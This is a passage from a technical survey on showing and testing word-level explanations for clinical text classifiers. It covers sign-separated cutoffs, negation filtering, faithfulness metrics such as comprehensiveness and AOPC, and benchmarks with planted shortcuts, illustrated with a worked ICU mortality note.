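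Separate cutoffs are useful when the note is long and the prediction is confident. Suppose twenty supporting terms score between 0.4 and 1.4, and the strongest opposing term scores −0.35. With a single cutoff, the opposing term appears only after all twenty supporting terms. A separate cutoff includes it in a short list, but alongside words that are up to four times as strong.

### Making the two sides comparable

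One remedy is to keep the separate cutoffs but colour both sides on the same scale. The table shows how strongly each of the four words on the sign-separated list is coloured, first with each side scaled to its own strongest word and then with both sides scaled to "intubated".

| Word | Score | Strength on its own side's scale | Strength on a shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| intubated | +1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
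| lactate | +0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ambulating | −0.45 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| afebrile | −0.35 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

On separate scales, "ambulating" looks as influential as "intubated", though its score is only a third as large. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that readers judge highlighted words against one another, not against a fixed reference, so separate scales can mislead them. The shared scale corrects this impression, but it doesn't show that "sepsis" is missing.

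Printing the total scores would show readers how much evidence the list omits. The display could show that the supporting terms add up to +3.00, of which 2.30 is listed, and that the opposing terms add up to −0.85, of which 0.80 is listed. Readers could then see that 0.70 of the supporting evidence is missing. The two totals need to stay separate, because a single sum of 2.15 could come from either the worked note or a note with one supporting term and no opposing terms. Popescu and colleagues print a single sum of all the word scores beside each death certificate, and they report that it is usually positive but sometimes negative.

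In long notes, many small scores can inflate the separate positive and negative totals. If 1,000 words score +0.002 each and another 1,000 score −0.002, the net sum does not change, but each side's total grows by 2.00 in magnitude. A display could then indicate that it shows only half of the supporting evidence when the other half is noise. Using separate totals also requires that the scoring method satisfy completeness and that the software not rescale the scores.

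An absolute floor removes trivial words that a relative cutoff lets through. The display would show a word only if it passed its side's cutoff and changed the log-odds by at least, say, 0.30, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.35. In the worked note, nothing would change. In the version without "ambulating" and "afebrile", the opposing side would be empty, and the display could show a message that no opposing term reached the floor. Developers have to apply the floor before any rescaling, because dividing by the largest score gives the top word a score of 1 in every note.

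The right floor is hard to set. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) point out in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that absolute scores tend to shrink as texts get longer, because more words share the total. A floor that suits a short radiology report may therefore leave the list for a discharge summary empty. The most defensible combination is probably a shared floor in log-odds, a maximum number of words on each side, and one colour scale for both. With a floor of 0.30 and a maximum of three words per side, the list for the worked note has "intubated", "lactate" and "sepsis" on one side and "ambulating" and "afebrile" on the other.

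### Rules in published clinical and biomedical work

An early example of a fixed cutoff is in *VetTag* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2019), which describes a model trained to assign 4,577 diagnosis codes to veterinary records. The researchers scored each word by the gradient of the predicted probability and counted it as salient if it scored at least 0.2. They chose this value because it selected 11 words per note on average, so the cutoff reflects the list length they wanted rather than a separate standard of importance. Notes from the university hospital that supplied the training data averaged 368 words, so the rule selected about 3% of the words.

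Without rescaling, a fixed cutoff on gradients of a probability would also tend to show the fewest words for the most confident predictions. The probability's gradient is the logit's gradient multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. A word with the same logit gradient therefore gets a score about 25 times lower when the model is 99% sure than when it is 50% sure.

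Zhang and colleagues also published the ten words most often salient for each of ten diagnosis categories, limited to words in a medical dictionary. The list for injuries includes "fracture", "wound" and "laceration", but also "this", "time" and "owner". The list for poisoning includes "chocolate", "charcoal" and "not". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the words agree with medical knowledge, and most do. The others may be noise, or the model may have picked up writing habits, such as starting an account of an accident with what the owner saw.

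Knafou, Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble of deep learning language models*, used signed scores but published only the highest positive ones. Their models sort COVID-19 papers for systematic reviews. They applied integrated gradients to about 600 new documents and listed the 20 words with the highest positive average score for each of three broad classes, leaving out words with fewer than five occurrences. These averages summarize many documents and can be wrong for any one of them. "Sectional" ranked highest for epidemiological studies. It occurred in seven documents, always with "cross" and "study", and the model labelled six of them as cross-sectional studies. It labelled the seventh a cohort study, apparently because it gave more weight to "retrospective".

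Averaging over documents can also hide a word's sign. A word that scores +0.9 in half the documents and −0.7 in the other half averages +0.1, so it looks like a weak supporting term even though it has a strong effect in every document. *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, a study of software that chooses protocols for neuroradiology scans, also ranks words by their average score. It lists the top five for each protocol, excluding words that appear in fewer than three texts. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* uses diagnosis codes and medications instead of free text. It counts how often each item falls within the top 10% of a patient's scores, relative to how often the item occurs, rather than averaging the scores.

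The clearest case of lost signs is *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports*, in which Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether the kidney tumours of 967 patients were benign or malignant. To explain how the model used the radiology reports, they computed integrated gradients and added up the absolute values across each token's embedding, which removed the signs. They averaged the scores for the pieces of each word and kept the 15 highest-scoring words per report. They then averaged the scores over the test reports and over five versions of the model. "Greater", "irregularly" and "huge" scored highest.

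Taking absolute values that early also counts effects that would otherwise cancel within a single token. "Aspirin", which scored −0.30 in the earlier gradient example, would score 0.75 this way.

Absolute scores don't show whether a word raised or lowered the probability of malignancy, yet Fan and colleagues describe larger values as a stronger positive contribution to a malignant prediction. The probabilities of benign and malignant add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and a word's absolute score is identical for both. The paper's examples of high-scoring words include "unchanged" and "simple", from the report of a patient with benign cysts. Those words probably lowered the probability of cancer, but a bar chart of absolute scores would not distinguish them from words that could raise it, such as "huge".

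The effect of a 15-word limit also depends on the length of the report. One of Fan and colleagues' examples, "Huge left renal mass is again partially observed", has only seven words of three letters or more. If that were the whole text, the limit would exclude none of them.

The colours also vary between studies. Zhang and colleagues use red for words that support the diagnosis, while Popescu and colleagues use red for words that oppose the prediction and green for words that support it. A coder who moved from one system to the other could mistake supporting words for opposing ones, or the reverse.

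### Filters that delete "no"

Fan and colleagues dropped words of one or two characters before ranking the rest. In *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) dropped tokens of the same length, along with numbers. Their model uses admission notes and clinical measurements to predict death in hospital for intensive care patients with heart failure. The filter removes uninformative words such as "of" and "is", but it also removes "no" and abbreviations such as "MI" (heart attack), "PE" (a blood clot in the lungs) and "HF" (heart failure). Because Gao and colleagues filtered tokens instead of whole words, "extubated", which their tokenizer splits into "ex", "tub" and "ated", would lose "ex".

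Deleting "no" from a list can reverse the list's apparent meaning. Suppose the worked note had "no fever" in place of "afebrile", and "no" scored −0.60 and "fever" +0.25. Together, the two words would lower the log-odds by 0.35. But the filter would leave only "fever", as a supporting term, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the patient had a fever that raised the risk.

Gao and colleagues showed the 20 highest-scoring tokens that they considered clinically meaningful, with "failure" and "pain" at the top. They acknowledge that negation can change the meaning of a word such as "fall" and plan to use NegEx, an algorithm that finds negated terms in clinical text. A program can also join negations to the next word, as Bakumenko and colleagues' does. This can keep "no fever" as a single entry with the combined score of −0.35, but only if the program joins the words before it filters by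 length.

### Choosing the length for each case

A fixed number of words will be too many for some notes and too few for others, so several researchers have tried choosing the number separately for each text. Kamp and colleagues (2023) select a word if its score is higher than the scores of both neighbours and above the average for the text. They tested this rule on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The rule selected an average of 7.3 words per example with integrated gradients and 4.5 with a version of SHAP, while human annotators had highlighted about four. For gradient methods, the rule produced more agreement with other scoring methods than very short fixed lists did, but not more than fixed lists of over five words.

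Requiring a word to score higher than its neighbours suits ordinary sentences, where adjacent high-scoring words often belong to one phrase, but clinical notes tend to list separate findings side by side. In "sepsis, lactate rising", the rule would drop "sepsis" because the next word, "lactate", scores higher, unless the software treats the comma as a separate token.

The average is also a low threshold in a long note. In the worked example, it is 0.31 over the seven words that affect the prediction, but 0.13 over all 16 words of the note, which is low enough to include "elderly". In a discharge summary, where most words score close to zero, almost any positive peak would exceed it.

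Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, use the model to choose how many words to list. Their method ranks the words, then masks the top one, the top two, and so on up to a limit, running the model each time. It picks the number of words that changes the output most when masked. This takes many runs of the model, but masking 2% of the words at a time made it about seven times faster on long texts.

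One of Chrysostomou and Aletras's four datasets consists of abstracts of biomedical trials, averaging 363 words, from which the model has to infer how a treatment compared with its alternative. The method could highlight up to 10% of the words and used about 7% on average. They compared these lists with fixed lists of 10%, using several scoring methods and both scattered words and continuous passages. The shorter lists scored 1.0 to 1.5 times as high on comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed. They scored 0.8 to 1.2 times as high on a measure of sufficiency, reversed so that higher is better. The gain in comprehensiveness is partly due to the method itself, which picks the length that makes removal matter most. The shorter lists did almost as well on sufficiency, which is better evidence for them.

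The method can leave out opposing terms if the ranking uses absolute scores. In the worked note, masking "intubated", "lactate" and "sepsis" lowers the predicted probability of death from 0.90 to 0.34. Masking "ambulating" as well raises it to 0.45, so the method stops at three words and omits "ambulating", the first opposing term. A display meant to show both supporting and opposing terms would need a separate cutoff for each, chosen where masking the supporting terms lowers the probability most and where masking the opposing terms raises it most.

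### Evidence on pooled and separate thresholds

No published study seems to compare sign-separated with pooled thresholds on clinical text. The nearest evidence comes from the same language inference task as the 2023 experiment. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) kept the neighbour rule but replaced the average of all scores with the average of the positive scores alone. Negative scores lower the overall average, so more words make the list when they are included. The change cut the list from 7.30 words to 3.47 for integrated gradients, and from 6.83 to 3.51 for gradient times input. The plain gradient has no negative scores, so its list stayed at 4.58 words.

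To check whether the longer lists agreed more than chance would predict, Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's scores among the words and measured how well the original list agreed with the shuffled one. With the pooled average as the cutoff, integrated gradients had an agreement of 0.60 with its own shuffled scores and 0.58 to 0.59 with the other methods. With the average of the positive scores as the cutoff, every method agreed better with the others than with its own shuffled scores. Long lists overlap by chance, and the pooled cutoff made the lists too long for the overlap to be informative.

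This is a good reason not to let negative scores set the cutoff for supporting terms. It only partly tests sign-separated thresholds, because the researchers discarded the opposing terms instead of giving them their own cutoff. They measured agreement between methods as a rough proxy for faithfulness, and caution that some methods may agree because of how they are built. Their examples averaged about 24 tokens, far fewer than most clinical notes. About 40% of the top four tokens for integrated gradients were common function words and another 10% were punctuation. A clinical display would have filtered out most of these.

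A direct comparison on clinical notes would need the same model, the same scores and the same number of displayed words for both rules. Sun and colleagues match the number of words when they compare types of explanation, because results for lists of different lengths are hard to compare. The comparison would also have to remove supporting and opposing terms separately. In the worked note, removing the top four words by signed score lowers the probability of death from 0.90 to 0.30. Removing the four words on the sign-separated list lowers it only to 0.66, because removing "ambulating" and "afebrile" raises it. The sign-separated list would therefore score worse on a test that removes every highlighted word at once, even though it shows the opposing evidence.

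## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

A sign-separated list scores badly when a test removes all its words at once, but the problem may be with the test rather than the list. To tell which, researchers need a definition of faithfulness precise enough that an explanation can fail to meet it.

### Defining faithfulness

The possible errors in an explanation depend on what it displays. A plain list implies that its words influenced the prediction more than the other words. Ranking the words also implies an order of influence, colouring them by sign implies a direction, and printing the scores implies an amount. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong or uninformative about another. A single-colour list with "intubated" and "ambulating", for example, correctly identifies influential words but doesn't show whether each one raised or lowered the predicted score.

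Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast MRI scans, hold that an explanation should identify everything that substantially influences the output and nothing else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, give a formal version. Let *A* be a scoring method, *f* a model, *D* the data, and *M* a measure of how well the scores match what the model used. The method is faithful at level γ for a class of models if

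*M*(*A*(*f*, *D*), *f*, *D*) ≥ γ for every model *f* in the class.

A single model below γ refutes the claim, but passing on any number of models doesn't prove it, because nobody can check the whole class. *M* is the difficult part because it requires knowing what the model used. Researchers either change the text and see how the output changes, or build a case where they know the answer in advance.

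This definition doesn't refer to readers, so agreement with human annotations measures plausibility and can't establish faithfulness. It doesn't refer to correct labels either, so explanations of the classifier that Poolpol and colleagues studied could be faithful even though the classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans. A faithful explanation may also have no clinical use, for example if the model relied on a confounder.

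Stability is distinct from faithfulness. An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar notes or for retrained copies of a model. A program that highlighted "sepsis" wherever the word occurred would be perfectly stable, regardless of how the model made its predictions. Two copies of a model trained from different random starting points may reach the same prediction from different words, and faithful explanations of them should then differ. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) therefore measured whether explanations differed more between models whose internal activations differed more.

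### Removing words and keeping only those words

The two most common removal measures come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Let *p*(*x*) be the predicted probability for the whole note, *R* the highlighted words, and *x*∖*R* the note without them. Then

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*∖*R*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*R*)

Comprehensiveness should be high because removing the words the model used should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low because those words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction.

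Both measures depend on the length of the list. In the worked note, "intubated" alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.22 and a sufficiency of 0.09. The list "lactate", "sepsis" and "elderly" does better on both, with 0.26 and 0.06, although it omits the most influential word. A fair comparison would use three words in each list. "Intubated", "lactate" and "sepsis" have a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of −0.05, which is negative because the classifier gives a higher probability for those three words alone than for the whole note.

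To avoid choosing a length, researchers often remove the words one after another and average the falls. The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write as

AOPC = (1/*N*) Σ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the first *i* words)], summed over *i* = 1 to *N*

where *f* is the model's output and *N* is the number of words. For comprehensiveness the removal starts with the highest-scoring word, and for sufficiency with the lowest.

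When the seven words that matter in the worked note are removed in order of their true signed scores, highest first, the probability of death falls from 0.90 to 0.68, 0.46, 0.34 and 0.30. It then rises to 0.31, 0.39 and 0.50 because the last three words removed are opposing terms. The average fall from 0.90 over the seven removals is 0.47, compared with 0.04 when the words are removed in the opposite order.

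These numbers need a control, because removing any words from a note may change the output. The usual control removes the same number of words at random. In the worked note, random removal lowers the probability to 0.81, averaged over every possible choice of four of the 16 words. If the control draws only from the seven words that affect the prediction, the average is 0.69. Nobody knows which words those are in a real note, but the difference shows that a list can easily do better than a control that removes mostly words like "with" and "on". A stricter control would remove the same types of words as those in the list, as well as the same number.

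### How sign enters the test

Removal tests usually assume that important words raise the output. The table shows the results for the worked note, where this assumption is only partly true.

| Words removed | Change in log-odds | Probability of death afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 |
| The four supporting terms | −3.00 | 0.30 |
| The top four by absolute score | −2.35 | 0.45 |
| "Ambulating" and "afebrile" | +0.80 | 0.95 |
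| Four of the 16 words at random, on average | −0.54 | 0.81 |

The top four words by absolute score are the four most influential, and they are in the correct order. Removing them lowers the probability less than removing the four supporting terms does, because they include "ambulating", whose removal raises the probability. The average fall over the whole curve is also smaller, at 0.40 instead of 0.47. Someone comparing the two rankings by comprehensiveness would conclude that the absolute one is less faithful, even though it ranks the words' influence correctly by magnitude.

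Removing a mixed list also doesn't test whether its signs are correct. If the software had coloured "intubated" as opposing and "ambulating" as supporting, the result would be the same, because the same words would be removed. Supporting and opposing lists therefore need separate tests. Removing the supporting terms should lower the target score by more than random removal does, and removing the opposing terms should raise it.

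The opposing test needs its own control. Removing two random words from the worked note lowers the log-odds of death by 0.27 on average, because the note as a whole pushes the prediction towards death. Removing "ambulating" and "afebrile" raises the log-odds by 0.80, so the signs assigned to these two words easily pass the test.

Log-odds are a better scale for this comparison than probability. A prediction of 0.90 can fall a long way but has little room to rise, so a gain of 0.05 looks trivial beside a loss of 0.60. Some versions of the measure leave out gains entirely. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, define comprehensiveness as max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*∖*R*)), so any rise counts as zero. Removing "ambulating" and "afebrile" therefore scores the same as removing "patient" and "today", which have no effect on the prediction.

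The test of keeping only the highlighted words can be split in the same way, starting from a blank note. Adding only the four supporting terms raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, while adding only "ambulating" and "afebrile" lowers it to 0.31. The test also has to measure the probability of the same label for every patient. Many programs instead measure the probability of whichever label the model predicted, which would make "intubated" an opposing term for a patient predicted to survive.

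### Text that the model has never seen

Deleting the supporting terms from the example note leaves "patient with, rising, overnight", which no clinician would write. A trained model may react to the unnatural text as well as to the missing evidence, in which case the drop in probability overstates how much the deleted words mattered. Researchers have raised this objection to removal tests for years, and two experiments on images show how large the problem can be.

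Zhang and colleagues set the weights of an image network by hand instead of training it, so they knew which pixels it used and could check whether removal tests ranked scoring methods in the correct order. One version of the network ignored unfamiliar colours, and the other responded to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. For a test that deletes pixels, the rank correlation with the correct order was 0.61 in the first version and 0.47 in the second. For a test that inserts pixels into an empty image, it was 0.42 in the first and 0.02 in the second. The tests were therefore much worse when the network responded to unfamiliar colours, but they were far from perfect even when it ignored them.

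Poolpol and colleagues removed patches from breast scans in several ways and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, which should be low if the important patches are removed first. When they painted the patches black, the six explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, but a random order scored 0.355. Any black patches apparently disrupted the model, and without the random control, the low scores would have suggested that the explanations were faithful. When they instead blocked the model's attention to the patches, random removal scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336.

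For text, the usual reply is to replace words with a token in the model's vocabulary. BERT, a widely used transformer, was first trained on text containing mask tokens, but its later training for a classification task normally doesn't include them. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) suggest this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* as one reason for their results with LIME, which also works by hiding words. LIME was mostly more precise with the token for unknown words than with the mask token. Comparing the results with random removal also partly addresses the problem, because removing random words damages the text too. But the damage may not be equal, since a note without "on" and "before" reads more normally than one without its nouns. The most sensible precaution is to repeat the test with several replacements and to distrust any ranking that changes.

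The remaining text looks like nonsense to a person, but that is a problem only if the model responds to it differently than it does to ordinary notes.

### Scores that depend on the model

Comprehensiveness can differ between two models even when both explanations are perfect. Edin and colleagues show this with two additive models that each take four features, all present. The features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 to the output in the first model and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Removing them from largest contribution to smallest lowers the output by an average of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second. The second model scores higher only because it depends mainly on one feature.

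Interactions between features have a larger effect. In another of their examples, the output is 0.7 if either of two features is present, plus 0.3 if either of another two is. Removing one feature of a pair changes nothing while the other remains. In a clinical note, "sepsis" and "septic" might be redundant in this way. The best possible removal order gives this model an AOPC of 0.60. If the model instead requires both features of each pair, even the worst possible order gives 0.65. A perfect explanation of the first model would therefore score lower than the worst explanation of the second.

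Tests that compare each word's score with the effect of removing it also fail when words are redundant. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two words is present. Removing one word changes nothing, so both scores should be 0. But removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores should also add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0.

Edin and colleagues propose to normalise AOPC by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could give for the same model and text:

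NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Finding these limits exactly means trying every order, which is impossible for more than about a dozen words, so they also offer an approximate search. They tested eight scoring methods on twelve models. For short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. On news articles, the models' comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalisation had a correlation of only 0.25. The rankings of scoring methods within a model changed much less, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99 across all the datasets.

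This objection is therefore serious when comparing explanations of two classifiers, including two training runs of the same classifier, but not when choosing a scoring method for one classifier. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies that made comparisons across models without normalising.

The correction is slow for clinical notes. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a fast graphics processor, and the number of model runs grows with the square of the length. At the same rate, a note of 2,000 tokens would take at least two and a half hours. Normalising also doesn't solve the problem of signs. In the worked note the limits are 0.04 and 0.47, so the correct ranking by absolute score gets 0.84 instead of 1.

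### Soft removal and its bias

Removing whole words ignores the sizes of their scores. Two methods that list the same four words get the same comprehensiveness, even if one assigns nearly all of the total score to "intubated" and the other spreads it evenly. Zhao and Aletras instead alter every word by an amount that depends on its score. Their soft sufficiency keeps each number in a word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's score and otherwise sets it to zero. A word that scores 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers, and a word that scores 0.1 keeps about 10%. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities. Whole words are removed only when a score is exactly 0 or 1.

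Zhao and Aletras compared the measures by diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a measure rates a real explanation as more faithful than random importance scores for the same text. They averaged diagnosticity over five scoring methods and four datasets, one of which consists of abstracts of biomedical trials.

| Measure | Hard removal | Soft removal |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
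| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft measures did better, but only soft comprehensiveness scored above the 0.5 expected by chance, and only slightly. Ties may account for some of the shortfall, because they count against a measure and the formulas turn every negative result into zero. Diagnosticity also assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. If some of the five scoring methods were no better than random on these models, a perfect measure would score about 0.5 for them. The figures don't show whether the measures or the explanations are at fault, but they give little reason to trust a small difference in either kind of measure.

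Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found another weakness in soft removal when they tested large language models that generate text from left to right. If a method gives high scores to most words, most of the text remains, so the prediction changes little. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better. That was better than integrated gradients, which kept 18 words and got 0.089, and the plain gradient, which kept 21 and got 0.087.

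Huang and Chan fix this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results. After this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency across five datasets for both models in the main comparison. But on comprehensiveness, they still scored slightly better than the plain gradient and gradient times input for one of the two models. Huang and Chan also introduce their own scoring method, which had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. They acknowledge that its dense scores suit soft measures better than tests that remove whole words.

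Soft removal also discards the signs of the scores. A probability can't be negative, so the software must first drop the signs or shift all the scores upwards. Shifting them gives a word with no influence a higher probability of being kept than "ambulating", which had a strong negative influence.

### The 2020 diagnostic study

Atanasova and colleagues published one of the first broad comparisons of scoring methods for text. They trained three types of network, including BERT, on pairs of sentences, film reviews and tweets, with five training runs of each. They masked the top 10% of tokens ranked by each scoring method, then the top 20%, and so on, and measured how quickly task performance dropped. They also compared the scores with words that people had marked. Models with high faithfulness did not always have high agreement with people, which supports treating faithfulness and plausibility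 as separate properties.

The researchers concluded that gradient methods did best overall. The results for BERT were more mixed and depended on whether they used the mean or the norm to reduce the numbers for each token to a single score. Lower values in the table are better.

| Score | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 49 | 56 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 38 | 49 | 39 |
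| Plain gradient, norm | 38 | 49 | 39 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 57 | 64 | 56 |
| Gradient times input, norm | 37 | 50 | 37 |

For gradient times input, the norm was far better than random on the short texts and the mean was no better than random. For the plain gradient, choosing the norm or the mean made no difference. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean smooths out differences among hundreds of values, but this smoothing should also affect the plain gradient.

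The reason may be how the study handled signs. Atanasova and colleagues say that they averaged the values, but not whether they took absolute values first. Captum, a popular software library for explaining neural networks, returns absolute values of the plain gradient by default. If the study used that default, positive and negative values could not cancel in its "mean" of the plain gradient, which would then rank words much as the norm does. They could still cancel in the mean of gradient times input. This would fit the table well, but the paper's results alone can't confirm it.

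On the film reviews, which average 835 tokens and are the closest in length to clinical notes, no method beat random removal for BERT by more than a fraction of a point. The measure is also imperfect because it depends on the correct labels. Masking a word that misled the model improves performance, so a method loses credit for correctly ranking such a word first.

The same study weakens another objection to removal tests, that they are themselves scoring methods and merely reward similar ones. Occlusion, which masks one word at a time and records the change in the output, is most like the test. Yet for BERT it scored 55 on sentence pairs, barely better than random, and 69 on film reviews, which was much worse.

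### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings and colleagues trained models to use words that the researchers had chosen, instead of judging explanations by what happens after words are removed. They inserted invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" at random positions in real texts and set the labels according to the tokens. These altered texts made up a sixth of the training data. The inserted tokens are shortcuts, features that predict the label without being real evidence for it.

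In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In another, that token determined the label only if a second special token was also present. In the most complex version, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. For the two-token versions, the researchers inserted single tokens into otherwise unaltered texts, so that one token alone did not reliably indicate the label.

The researchers then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On new texts that each contained a shortcut, the BERT models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The shortcuts therefore determined the predictions, so a faithful method should rank them first.

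Precision here is the share of the top one or two tokens that belong to the shortcut. The table gives the range over three datasets and three types of shortcut. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time.

| Score | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the plain gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the plain gradient | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
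| Integrated gradients (logit target, mask or unknown-word baseline) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts) | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

For BERT, the norm of the gradient clearly performed best, although some researchers had rejected it because it has no sign. The mean of the gradient, computed here with signs kept, performed poorly. Another team, citing the 2020 study, had used the mean and found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute that result to the use of the mean.

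The settings used for integrated gradients also affected its results. With a zero baseline, it gave the same results for BERT as gradient times input. With a mask baseline, changing the target from the logit to the probability lowered its precision for a single-token shortcut in toxic comments from 0.69 to 0.27. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference.

This is stronger evidence than a removal test provides, because the researchers knew what decided the label. Its scope is narrower, however, because a planted token is a rare, decisive clue, whereas a predicted risk of death may depend on dozens of weak ones. Each result also comes from a single training run. The shortcut always supported the predicted label, so the experiment didn't test whether any method can recognise an opposing term. The norm's high precision is good evidence that it finds influential words in BERT, but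 it doesn't support displaying supporting and opposing terms in separate lists.

### Known answers with signs

*AttributionLab* includes features that count against the prediction. The images contain patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network must name the colour that covers the most pixels. It counts the pixels of each colour and converts the counts into probabilities that add up to 1. Pixels of the target colour therefore raise its probability, and pixels of the other patches lower it. Because Zhang and colleagues set all the weights, they knew the correct sign of every pixel's contribution.

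They had a good reason for not training the network: in a separate experiment, a trained network reached 100% accuracy on images with two sets of informative objects, one at the edge and one in the centre, but used only those at the edge. High accuracy on designed data therefore doesn't prove that a model uses every feature the designers intended. The checks by Bastings and colleagues reduce this worry for planted tokens, since a model without the shortcut could only guess, but they don't show how much each token in a pair contributed.

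Zhang and colleagues measured precision as the share of the total score that fell on relevant pixels, and recall as the share of relevant pixels that the scores covered. A method passed if its F1 score was at least 0.5. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored the signs of the scores. It failed both when they compared positive scores with the pixels that raised the probability and when they compared negative scores with the pixels that lowered it. It often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour. A two-colour word list with the same fault would show the right words in the wrong colours, and a removal test on the whole list would not detect it.

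Integrated gradients passed with the true background colour as the baseline but failed with black, even though the background was a nearly black grey. A clinical note has no known background of this kind, so nobody can be sure which baseline is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested only image networks and did not build a transformer. By their own definition, the failures refute a general claim of faithfulness for networks like theirs, but they don't show how often signs are wrong in text.

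### Sentences with swapped pronouns

Wilming, Dox and colleagues (2026) created *GECOBench*, a text benchmark, by changing the gender of people in 1,610 sentences about the plots of well-known books. "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt", and a non-binary version uses "they". A second dataset also changes the words for the other people, so "Aunt" becomes "Uncle". A model has to classify each sentence by gender. The versions are otherwise nearly identical, so the changed words are the only ones associated with the label.

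The benchmark measures the share of the total score that falls on the changed words, after converting all scores to positive numbers. Integrated gradients, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP did consistently well for several versions of BERT. In the dataset where only words for the subject changed, most methods gave those words less than a quarter of the total score.

The gradient norm did well in the planted-shortcut test but poorly here because that test measures the precision of the ranking, while this benchmark measures the share of the total score. Suppose "she" has a norm of 3 and each of the other 19 words in a sentence has a norm of 1. "She" ranks first, so precision is perfect, but it has only 3/22, or 14%, of the total score. Norms are almost never zero, which puts them at a disadvantage in this benchmark, though a threshold would remove most of the low-scoring words from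 a display.

The best result in GECOBench came from a method that doesn't use the model. It scores each word by its statistical association with the label in the data. Its scores are the same whichever model it is meant to explain, so they can be faithful only by coincidence. Wilming and colleagues say they set out to test whether explanations highlight words associated with the label, and they regard measures of what a model "used" as potentially misleading.

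That makes the benchmark useful for detecting bias but ambiguous as a test of faithfulness. If a biased model relied on "kitchen" to classify a sentence as female, a faithful explanation would highlight that word and lose points for it. Wilming and colleagues note that a developer who sees such a highlight can't tell whether it comes from a bias in the model or from another artefact. Deleting "kitchen" and running the model again would help distinguish the two.

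## Whether the top-ranked terms drive predictions in clinical text

Deleting the highest-ranked words from a clinical document usually changes the prediction much more than deleting random words does. A few studies have shown this for medical coding, length of stay and medical text classification, but none of them ran the test on predictions of death. Some also found that documents repeat information, so a model can often do without words it normally uses. Only one study tested supporting and opposing terms separately, and it used journal abstracts.

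### Attention weights and gradients

Many clinical classifiers have an attention layer, which takes a weighted average of a note's tokens. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they look like ready-made importance scores. Edin and colleagues point out that most studies of explainable medical coding used these weights without comparing them with any other method.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, compared attention weights with gradients on several clinical tasks. They used MIMIC-III notes to predict readmission, death within a year and 25 acute conditions, and the records of 7,174 patients from another Boston hospital to predict complications of hip and knee surgery. For each note, they measured the rank correlation between the weights and gradients, which is 1 if both put the words in the same order and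 0 if the orders are unrelated. Depending on the task, the average correlation was between 0.24 and 0.49 for LSTMs, and between 0.55 and 0.89 for a much simpler network that processes each word's embedding on its own. The difference makes sense because an LSTM mixes information from neighbouring words before the attention layer, so the weight on one position may reflect several words.

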